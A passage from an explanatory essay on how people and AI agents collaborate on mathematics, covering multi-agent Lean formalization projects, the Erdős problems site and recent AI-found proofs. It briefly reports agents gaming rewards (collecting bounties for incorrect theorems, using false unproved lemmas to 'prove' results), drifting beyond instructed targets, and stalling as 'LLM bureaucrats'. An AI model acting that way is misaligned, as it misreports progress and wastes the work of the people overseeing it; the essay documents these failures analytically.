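| Prover | Replace the "sorry" in one theorem with a proof | 8,704 |
| Maintainer | Work on a problem from a shared list, if necessary across several files | 6,467 |
| Reviewer | Check either the mathematical meaning or the quality of submitted code | 13,602 |
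| Others | Look for duplicated code, stale problems and missing targets | 1,188 |

Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and submitted its changes for review. Two reviewers read each submission, one for the mathematics and one for the code, and either could ask for changes or reject it. Approved submissions joined a queue, where the system checked that the whole project still compiled before merging them. The agents left messages for each other in the code and in a folder of short text files called issues, each describing a problem.

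### Following one definition through the system

The hardest part of the book to formalize was the Bender-Knuth involution, which the book uses to prove that certain polynomials are symmetric. It acts on semistandard tableaux, which are arrangements of numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. The involution turns a tableau into another one in which the number of 1s and the number of 2s have changed places. (It works the same way for any other pair of consecutive numbers.)

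A 1 directly above a 2 has to stay as it is, and so does that 2. The remaining 1s and 2s are free. In each row we compare the number of free 1s and free 2s and change only the surplus. For example, if the free entries are 1 2 2 2, there are two more 2s than 1s, so we change the two leftmost 2s to 1s and get 1 1 1 2.

The book takes five pages, with drawings and worked examples, to define this map and show that it always produces a valid tableau. The agents first wrote two definitions, for two proofs that used the map, and both were wrong. One ignored the matching of 1s with 2s and changed every entry that was allowed to change. The other changed the rightmost surplus 2s instead of the leftmost, which would turn 1 2 2 2 into 1 2 1 1 and put the row out of order.

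Provers then proved the lemmas that were true even for the faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they left counterexamples and comments and filed issues, but none of them traced the problem to its source. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the reviewers made this worse by insisting that new submissions should not break existing code, since correcting a definition usually breaks the proofs that depend on it. The agents assigned to look for problems across the whole project did not look closely enough to find this one.

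The researchers therefore paused the run a few times and had separate agents write detailed reports on what was blocking each remaining target. The reports became new issues for the maintainers. The researchers deliberately avoided studying the proofs, so they contributed no mathematics, but they recognized when the system was stuck. None of the 30,000 agents had the role Tao had in the Freiman-Ruzsa project, where he caught a volunteer's false step because he understood the whole argument.

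### What the count of successful agents means

Gloeckle and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent submitted a change and the system merged it. By this definition, only about 3,300 of the agents succeeded, or 3,490 in the more detailed breakdown. Reviewers could not count as successful, however useful they were, because they do not submit changes. Excluding reviewers, about 21 percent of the runs succeeded. The count also includes submissions that only edited the list of issues, so it measures merged work more than finished mathematics.

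Of the runs that failed, technical failures and restarts cut off 6,120, which accounted for about half of all the text the model processed. In another 4,668, the agent reported that it could not proceed until someone had solved a different problem. The system tried these again later without tracking which task depended on which. A further 976 reached the limit of ten rounds of review.

The merge queue was another obstacle because it handled one submission at a time. While a submission waited, others changed the project, so it might no longer fit when its turn came. Its agent then had to revise it and rejoin the queue. Some agents gave up and filed an issue, which made the system launch a maintainer, whose own submission lengthened the queue. At such times, adding agents would have slowed the project down. Nielsen had warned of a similar limit on large online conversations.

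Agents also drifted from their targets. The book mentions Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a rectangle with dominoes, without proving it. Agents had instructions to leave such results alone, but once the formula was in the Lean files with a "sorry", provers treated it as a task and began building the theory needed to prove it. When stricter rules required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, many became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who did little but explain why they could not work. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more code. They defined one simple type of object three times, and an attempt to replace these with a shared definition temporarily added a fourth.

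Gloeckle and colleagues think they could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten with the same model, mainly by fixing the software, preventing unnecessary work and launching tasks in order of dependency. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up system that schedules tasks by dependency. According to slides from Meta (2026), it produced 500,000 lines of Lean from 26 textbooks. Some of its agents still kept retrying one failing strategy, and others gave up as soon as they found some background theory missing.

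### Four agents competing for bounties

In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) tried to do without central planning. They borrowed the idea of bounties from Flyspeck and let four agents compete to prove theorems from about 200 pages of a topology textbook. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Megalodon proof checker.

A single agent first wrote 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements, and set a bounty on each theorem based on how much work it expected the proof to take. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying a tenth of its bounty, and during that time no other agent could collect the bounty. Agents could also state their own lemmas and offer bounties for them. In 63 hours the formal text grew from 19,000 to 121,000 lines, at a cost of about $150.

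The agents divided up some of the work. One theorem states that the loops starting and ending at a given point of a space form a group, if we treat two loops as equal when one can be continuously deformed into the other. An agent named Alice proved this theorem and most of the results it needed. Another agent, Bob, proved two of the other results for bounties, as well as 11 small lemmas that Alice used but that carried no reward. Agents offered bounties on their own lemmas, and about 29 percent of those that were collected went to a different agent.

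Competition also wasted effort. Bob had almost finished a proof of 3,716 lines but had not reserved the theorem, because he already held the maximum of ten reservations. Alice replaced his proof with a complete one and took the bounty.

The people involved wrote the rules, checked the initial statements, modified the proof checker, and once reset Charlie's balance after he collected bounties for incorrect theorems. They also fixed the definitions in advance so that agents could not change them to make theorems easier. The serious drawback was that agents could not correct a flawed definition either. The definition of sine and cosine listed properties that many pairs of functions share, including the pair where cosine is always 1 and sine is always 0. The agents never managed to prove that the loops on a circle correspond to the whole numbers, and Brown and colleagues suspect that this definition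 was partly to blame. The agents' proof of the Brouwer fixed point theorem depends on that unproved result.

### Prove2Me: splitting a theorem before anyone has proved the parts

Prove2Me is an open platform where anyone can set an AI agent to work on a shared formalization project. Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Prove2Me*, 2026) designed it to avoid the bottleneck Meta had run into. The platform stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement after it is published. A proof can use any other statement on the platform, even one nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and every unproved statement it uses becomes a new task.

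Their example is a theorem about the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube. If we choose more than half of the corners, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. On a square, any three corners include one that neighbours the other two.

The proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner, in which an entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbours and 0 otherwise. With a suitable choice of signs, half of the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space) are √*n* and the other half −√*n*. We then keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners. This removes fewer than half of the rows, so a theorem by Cauchy implies that the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*. By a third lemma, the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of chosen neighbours that any corner has, so some corner has at least √*n* of them.

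The proof-sketch derives the theorem from these three lemmas and a small technical one. Different agents can then prove the lemmas without compiling, or even downloading, the main theorem. When an agent proves the last lemma, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Tao had seen the same decoupling in the Freiman-Ruzsa project, but here agents can propose the divisions themselves. In this project, one agent based a sketch on a lemma that a second agent then disproved, and the first agent supplied a corrected version with the missing condition.

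People decide what each project should prove. The person who starts a project must confirm every definition and main statement individually, and a moderator checks the project before it opens. For people who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the source translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics so they can compare it with the original. The precaution seems necessary, since Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of formally proved statements faithfully expressed the intended claim.

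Users completed several projects between June and the end of July 2026. The largest covered the textbook *Bandit Algorithms*. Six agents, running on two people's consumer subscriptions, wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days, somewhat more than Meta's 30,000 runs had produced.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used the platform to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. They finished in eleven days. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and fills 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

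Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform of the same name, adds that they duplicated work. On the platform, agents could see which statements were still open and search for results that others had already proved.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents what to work on first. The agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, who argued that a certain case was fine. Another agent worked the case out and found a counterexample before anyone started on a proof.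 The agents' review was more effective than the review in Meta's system, where faulty definitions survived long enough for provers to build on them.

### The Poincaré conjecture: more planning by people

In 2002–2003, Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge is topologically equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes how three AI engineers worked with mathematicians and Lean experts to formalize the proof. People had a much larger part in this work than in the Fermat project.

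The work began in May 2026 with an attempt to formalize a large amount of textbook background. It produced about 500,000 lines but progressed slowly, and the quality was disappointing. In September the team started again with 90 milestones spread through the proof. For each, they specified the exact Lean statement, its definitions and the results it depended on. Mathematicians reviewed the statements before or while the agents worked on the proofs. The main formalization then took slightly more than two weeks and cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers.

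Mathematicians also stepped in when agents got stuck. One milestone about deforming curves needed a ring-shaped surface joining two loops. The statement had relied on the loops winding around a circle the same number of times. A reviewer found that this did not guarantee such a surface, so the team added its existence as an assumption. In another case, the agents could not apply a known theorem because it covered only complete spaces. A mathematician identified the local version they needed and supplied references, which gave the agents a clear set of smaller tasks.

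Reviewing the milestones was practical because there were only 90, whereas the initial proof had about 3.2 million lines. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes another formalization system, takes 10,000 lines a day as a fast pace for an engineer reading Lean. Reading this proof once at that pace would take most of a year. But *Numina Fuse* also found that drafting, reviewing and proving every blueprint entry in turn was especially slow, and it recommends letting agents choose tasks and change the plan as they write, as on Prove2Me. Reviewing milestones is compatible with this approach if people fix a small number of important statements and leave the rest to the agents.

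### Projects that people began and AI finished

In July 2025, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Terence Tao announced that their effort to formalize the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes there are below a given number, had slowed after 18 months. In September, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had finished the formalization in three weeks. Gauss completed the part that remained after people had spent 18 months setting up and developing the project, so the two periods cover different work.

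Gauss later finished a formalization of Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest packings of equal balls in 8 and 24 dimensions. Human experts had again set up the project and done the early development. Gloeckle and colleagues report that Gauss turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines of Lean, about 5,000 per page, compared with around 260 per page for Grinberg's textbook. Research papers leave far more to the reader. Math Inc. has not disclosed how much computing this took, so outsiders can't compare its cost with a human team's.

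Fermat's Last Theorem is a less clear case. Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London had been formalizing it since 2024 with a five-year grant of £1 million. Anthropic's agents followed the group's blueprint for the opening step and adapted 106 files from that project and one other human project. But most of their proof follows an older route than the one Buzzard chose.

The two groups also wanted different things. Buzzard writes in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he and several colleagues spent most of 2025 on one theorem about a space of automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions that the proof relies on. He could have assumed the theorem, which had been known since the 1960s, but he wanted some of the main ideas in its proof in Mathlib. In a passage that ajs1998 (2026) quotes on the forum Hacker News, Buzzard adds that he had promised his funders only to reduce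 Fermat's theorem to results from the 1980s, whereas Anthropic's agents proved everything.

None of the agents' code can go into Mathlib in its present form. The Next Web reports that the library does not accept AI reviews, that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and that about 3,000 submissions were already open. Buzzard saw the result as evidence that AI could soon formalize new research as it appears, but he said the result added nothing to the mathematics because hardly anyone doubted the original proof.

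### Tao's number theory network

In 2025 Tao started a project that uses AI to connect many papers instead of formalizing a single theorem. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes it as a "living spreadsheet" of results about prime numbers, all checked in Lean. Dozens of people have contributed, including three students Tao co-supervises.

Number theorists often prove estimates that hold for all "sufficiently large" numbers without working out how large that is. Explicit results fill in the constants. For example, the sum of log *p* over all primes *p* up to *x* is roughly *x*, and one explicit result shows that the difference is at most 0.0000006*x* once *x* passes *e*³⁰, or about 10 trillion. Many papers take such constants from earlier papers, so an error can spread from one to the next, and an improvement may take years to reach all the results that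 depend on it. Tao hopes to cut that delay to days or hours.

The participants have formalized several classical theorems, one of which is now in Mathlib, and some newer results. Many entries are still statements without proofs. The participants have also found a few errors in the literature, mostly minor. Numerical tables were often wrong in the final digit because of rounding, so each bound in the Lean version is slightly weaker than the published one.

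The students are developing AI tools that adapt the existing proofs to new constants. The tools work well for small changes, but they take several hours to find a suitable argument and do not always find the best one.

The AI systems were very useful for writing proofs, but they often relied on mistakes in statements that had not yet been proved. Anything follows from a false statement, so a system could use one to "prove" any theorem it was given. Human reviewers usually noticed at once that a proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed the problem only when other difficult theorems later became easy too. The systems were also good at finding counterexamples to false statements, but searches of the whole collection did not catch every mistake.

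Tao thought he could use more AI here than in most projects because the work was tedious, unlikely to compete with human-led efforts, and mostly unsuitable for Mathlib. The contributors therefore accepted lower standards of organization than a permanent library would require.

### More agents or better models?

The projects differ in too many ways to show how much the number of agents mattered:

| Project | Models | Agents | Lines | Time | Estimated cost |
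|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook | Claude 4.5 Opus | 30,000 runs | 130,000 | 1 week | $100,000 |
| Agent Hunt | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Codex 5.3 | 4 | 102,000 | 63 hours | $150 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Dozens | 13 million | 11 days | $300,000 |
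| Poincaré conjecture | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Not stated | 3.2 million | Just over 2 weeks | $25,000 |

The projects' costs and agent counts are not comparable. Meta's cost figure is based on prices per unit of text, while three of the others are based on subscriptions. The Next Web calculated the figure for Fermat from the public price of a similar model, and the figure for the Poincaré conjecture leaves out the team's salaries. An "agent" can mean a brief run on one task, as at Meta, or a run that continues for days.

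The newer projects handled much harder mathematics without using more agents, as far as the published figures show. This suggests that better models mattered a great deal. But the Prove2Me projects also organized the work in a new way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

The evidence for organization has the same weakness. The Next Web treats the platform as the only change between the failed and successful attempts at Fermat's theorem, but Anthropic names a model only for the successful run, which also used new software to manage the agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute their faster progress after September to the milestones rather than simply to more computing. But they probably also had better models by then, since Prove2Me's users were still working with older ones in July.

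Agent Hunt offers the most direct comparison between one agent and several. Its four agents wrote about 39,000 lines a day, while a single agent working on an earlier part of the same textbook averaged about 7,000. More agents can save time when the tasks are independent. Brown and colleagues call the comparison rough and point out that the ability to prove major theorems matters too. Their four agents wrote about twice as many lines a day as Meta's 30,000 runs, which produced some 19,000 a day in a different formal language.

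None of these studies varied the number of agents while keeping the model, the book and the organization the same. As future work, Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the system for coordinating agents.

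## The Erdős problems website: people and AI systems on one public list

On the Erdős problems website, people and AI systems work through a public list of problems that anyone can comment on. They look for new proofs, whereas the agents in the formalization projects mostly started from proofs that people had already found. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the site, which collects the questions of Paul Erdős, including the discrepancy problem that Polymath5 attempted. Erdős scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers and often offered cash prizes for answers. The questions range from obscure puzzles that nobody had thought about for decades to some of the most famous problems in combinatorics.

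### The list and its comment threads

Bloom began the list for his own use in early 2023, with a couple of hundred problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By August 2025 he had nearly 1,000, and he added a comment thread to each. In the previous twenty months, 111 problems had moved from open to solved, some because somebody had rediscovered an old proof.

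Each problem has its own page with a status, a short history and references. The page for *Erdős Problem #143*, for example, describes a partial solution by three mathematicians and includes thanks to two other people for their help. Visitors can announce that they are working on a problem, want collaborators, or think it looks tractable. Bloom credits people by name even for correcting typos and supplying references. He also has to decide what counts as a solution. In the Lean community's chat in February 2026, he called this partly a matter of taste, for instance when someone has proved a statement for all large numbers and only a finite calculation remains.

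The threads brought together people who would probably not have met otherwise. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102 in November 2025. Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw in the argument, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn convinced him that it was correct. As in the Polymath projects, a few people wrote a large share of the comments. The four most prolific were the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan, Bloom, Tao and van Doorn.

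On 17 October 2026, a database that Bloom and Tao maintain listed 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 open, according to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. People or AI systems had proved 336 conjectures, disproved 139, and resolved 101 questions of other kinds. Of these solutions, 313 had Lean proofs. In the database's first snapshot, Willems reports, about 35 percent of the problems were resolved and only about three had a Lean proof. The number of open problems has hardly changed since then, because Bloom added new ones about as fast as others solved the old ones.

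### From finding old solutions to writing new ones

AI systems first helped by searching the literature. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the open problems, and it found a paper with the answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, Scientific American reports. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the solutions were already in print.

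Tao started a public record of what AI systems had contributed. After some months, it showed that they had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved. Most of this help was still literature search, according to a Scientific American passage reprinted by Human Progress. In many other cases, a model combined existing theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model proved something new with little human input.

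People and AI systems shared the work on problem 367 almost evenly. Van Doorn proposed a disproof that relied on an identity. Tao used Google's Gemini Deep Think to verify the identity, and Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's Aristotle system to formalize the proof in Lean. In *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, dwohnitmok quotes Tao's remark that AI assistance on the site was "now becoming routine".

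### Problem 728: who did what

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, met on a chat server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They had learned to make the problems sound easier than they were, since the model made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

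Their next success, on Problem 728 on 4 January 2026, held up. The problem involves factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks whether *a*! × *b*! can divide *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by a given multiple of log *n*, and *a* and *b* are sizeable fractions of *n*. For example, if *a* = 5, *b* = 7 and *n* = 10, the excess is 2, and 5! × 7! divides 10! × 2! with quotient 12.

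The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + *k*. The question is then whether the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. In the example, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, so the two numbers are 21 and 252. We can check divisibility by comparing how many times each prime divides the two numbers. By Kummer's theorem, a prime *p* divides the second number once for each carry when we add *m* to itself in base *p*. In base three, 5 is written as 12, and adding 12 to 12 produces two carries, so 9 divides 252. Most large values of *m* produce many carries in every small base. A counting argument shows that some of them also avoid the rare cases in which a prime divides the first number unusually often.

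The division of labour was as follows:

| Contributor | Part |
|---|---|
| Bloom and commenters on the site | Worked out what Erdős had meant to ask |
| Barreto and Price | Chose the problem and prompted the model |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Found the argument |
| Barreto, using Aristotle | Had the proof checked formally |
| Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT | Turned the formal proof into a readable paper |

Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The people involved therefore supplied little of the mathematics, but they made the question precise, checked the literature and explained the answer. Tao added that people had previously proved similar results by similar methods.

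Price also developed a routine for other problems. He asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy check the answer, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the result, so he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can. In May 2026 the two co-authored a solution to problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others.

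Bloom was surprised that most of the new results up to that point had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from companies with better ones. Open access had brought in people whom a conventional collaboration would have missed, as it had in the Busy Beaver Challenge. It also brought in papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system had written and checked but no person had read. A forum has no defence against such papers unless the proofs come with a formal version.

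### Trials that recorded the failures

A list of solved problems shows nothing about how many attempts failed. Three trials give both figures, the first two by separate teams at Google DeepMind:

| Trial | Attempted | Resolved | Not resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures | 13, of which 9 already had solutions in print | 687 |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 344 |
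| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures | 2 | 66 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, four other models | The same 68 each | 0 | All |

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements DeepMind resolved in May belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. The status of another depended on how one reads the word "density", and two remain open because the system settled only some parts or a variant. Bloom had long objected to using his site to test AI, since many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

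For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he therefore picked the open problems he thought most difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost about $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with varying budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. All ten completed attempts at two of the problems succeeded, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. Only three problems had mixed results, where a second or third try could change the outcome. Gowers's calculation about sharing ideas had assumed that people's chances are independent, but copies of one model evidently have much the same strengths and weaknesses, though the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments.

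One of the additional successes was problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931, aged 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. It resolved the problem in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384. Bloom found the argument easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and posted a sketch of his version on the site.

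A single agent made each attempt and could delegate tasks to subagents. In an earlier trial on different conjectures, agents that could delegate did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools, and neither did agents with access to a large collection of papers.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a much more important conjecture, about how many pairs of *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) quotes a standard reference book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry.

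A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs at that distance, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Shrinking the grid gives more. A point well inside a grid of whole-number coordinates has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until this distance becomes one unit, a very large grid has nearly 8*n* pairs. Other distances give even more, and the number of pairs per point grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but very slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. He expected the maximum to be *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

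The model constructed arrangements in which the number of pairs is at least *n* to a fixed power greater than 1. The square grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Here 65 factorizes as both (1 + 8*i*)(1 − 8*i*) and (4 + 7*i*)(4 − 7*i*), which is why so many grid points lie √65 apart. The model used number systems with more such factorizations and turned their elements into points in the plane. Value the Markets' *AI Breakthrough in Mathematics* lists infinite class field towers and the Golod-Shafarevich theorem among the model's tools. A class field tower is a sequence of number systems, each containing the one before, and the theorem shows that some towers never end. Roughly, each step up such a tower multiplies both the number of points and the number of neighbours each point has, so the number of neighbours per point grows at least as fast as a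 fixed power of *n*.

At first the gain was tiny. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, puts the exponent at about 1 + 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised it to about 1.014. The best known upper bound on the exponent is 4/3, so its true value is still unknown.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains its importance and gives a streamlined version. *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) names Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman among the verifiers, and Bloom contributed remarks. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, as Ars Technica's *An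 OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports. Most experts had believed the conjecture, and nobody had made these methods work on it before. Within weeks, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### One run, many attempts or many agents

A proof can come from one long run of a model, one of many separate attempts, or a group of cooperating agents. OpenAI's description is not specific enough to tell which of these produced the unit distance result. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, states that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a claim that the model Astra could solve the problem in about 48 percent of single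 attempts, without Lean or other special software. If the claim is right, one run is often enough, but that does not establish how the model found the original disproof.

The ten August results cost less than $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026), who noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In September, by contrast, 10,000 of the company's agents worked for 88 hours on a single problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the resulting proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years.

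On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that it had begun training on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of results, each of which settles an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them.

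OpenAI says that nearly all of these results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI adds that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The 372 results are therefore mostly separate work by one system rather than the product of a large group of agents. It is harder to tell what happened inside a run, because OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

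These proofs also drew on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The model applied the trick to two of its problems, which Sauer thought could hardly be more different.

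### Sharing the work of understanding

Even before October, some of the site's regulars had begun to explain proofs more than find them. Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". Tao had also stepped away from the site to get other work done. Van Doorn kept going, and he credits AI with the main ideas in many of his recent papers. But he works to understand, simplify and generalize those ideas, and he thinks his proofs end up easier to read than ChatGPT's.

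The October release created far more of this work than the site's regulars could do. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), about 300 of the main results, or 42 percent of the manuscripts, had Lean proofs. Within two days, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. Someone had to check the informal proofs, and a formal proof does not show which idea made it work or where that idea came from.

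Many mathematicians objected to being given this job. The Association for Human Mathematics protested in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body of nine mathematicians and physicists, including Gowers. After a survey drew more than 600 replies, AGMAI stressed in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that human understanding remained essential, and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI followed some of the advice on publication but continued this testing.

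Others organized people to read the manuscripts. On 24 October, in *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite them in a shared repository, since many were hard to follow and lacked citations. They also asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field. In November, seven researchers announced MathHelm (2026), a forum where people register under their real names and comment on AI-generated papers. Commenters can explain one step, supply a missing reference or ask a question without having to judge a whole paper.

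In 2009, Gowers asked for small, unfinished contributions of this sort to help find a proof. They may be better suited to explaining manuscripts. The manuscripts are separate, so hundreds of people can read different ones at once, and a note on one lemma is useful even if its author never understands the rest. But each manuscript still needs a few readers who know its field, and opening a forum does not create more such readers.

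It is also unclear whether universities will reward the effort. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends more large-scale collaborations and formal credit for taking part in them. Junior members of Polymath8 had the same worry thirteen years earlier, even though the theorem was their own work.

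## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Regulars on the Erdős problems site share a list but mostly work on different problems, whereas everyone in the first Polymath project worked on the same one. The eight cases also differ in how people checked the work, how they could tell whether they were making progress, and where the decisive step came from:

| Case | Did the problem divide? | Who or what checked the work | Measure of progress | Who took part | Source of the decisive step |
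|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density Hales-Jewett theorem | Very little | Participants, then referees | None | 118 people posted, about 6 stayed to the end | The core group |
| Erdős discrepancy problem | Very little | Participants, then referees | None for the proof | 107 people posted | Tao, using work by Matomäki and Radziwiłł |
| Gaps between primes | Into five parts | Participants, then referees | Size of the gap | 199 people posted, one or two dozen were active | Zhang before the project, then Maynard |
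| Formalizing known proofs | Into lemmas | Proof assistants | Lemmas left to prove | 11 to 22 named people per project | Authors of the original proofs |
| Fifth Busy Beaver number | Into machines and methods | Other programmers, then Coq | Machines left to decide | About 400 people wrote messages, 19 became authors | mxdys, using many other people's methods |
| Equational theories | Into 22 million questions | Lean | Questions left to answer | More than 50 people | Provers and small tables for most questions, a few people for the hardest |
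| AI agents formalizing mathematics | Into lemmas | Proof assistants, with AI and human reviewers | Statements left to prove | From 4 agents to 30,000 runs | Authors of the original proofs |
| Erdős problems site | Into separate problems | Commenters, increasingly with Lean | Problems left open | Anyone may comment | Usually one person or one run of a model |

Groups made steady progress when they could split the problem and count what remained. The first two projects, whose participants could do neither, drew similar numbers of people, but only one produced a proof, so group size does not explain the difference. Most of the projects that divided most neatly started from a proof somebody else had found. The Busy Beaver Challenge and the Equational Theories Project instead divided the search for new proofs, but their problems came as long lists of separate cases.

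### Who wrote the posts and who had the ideas

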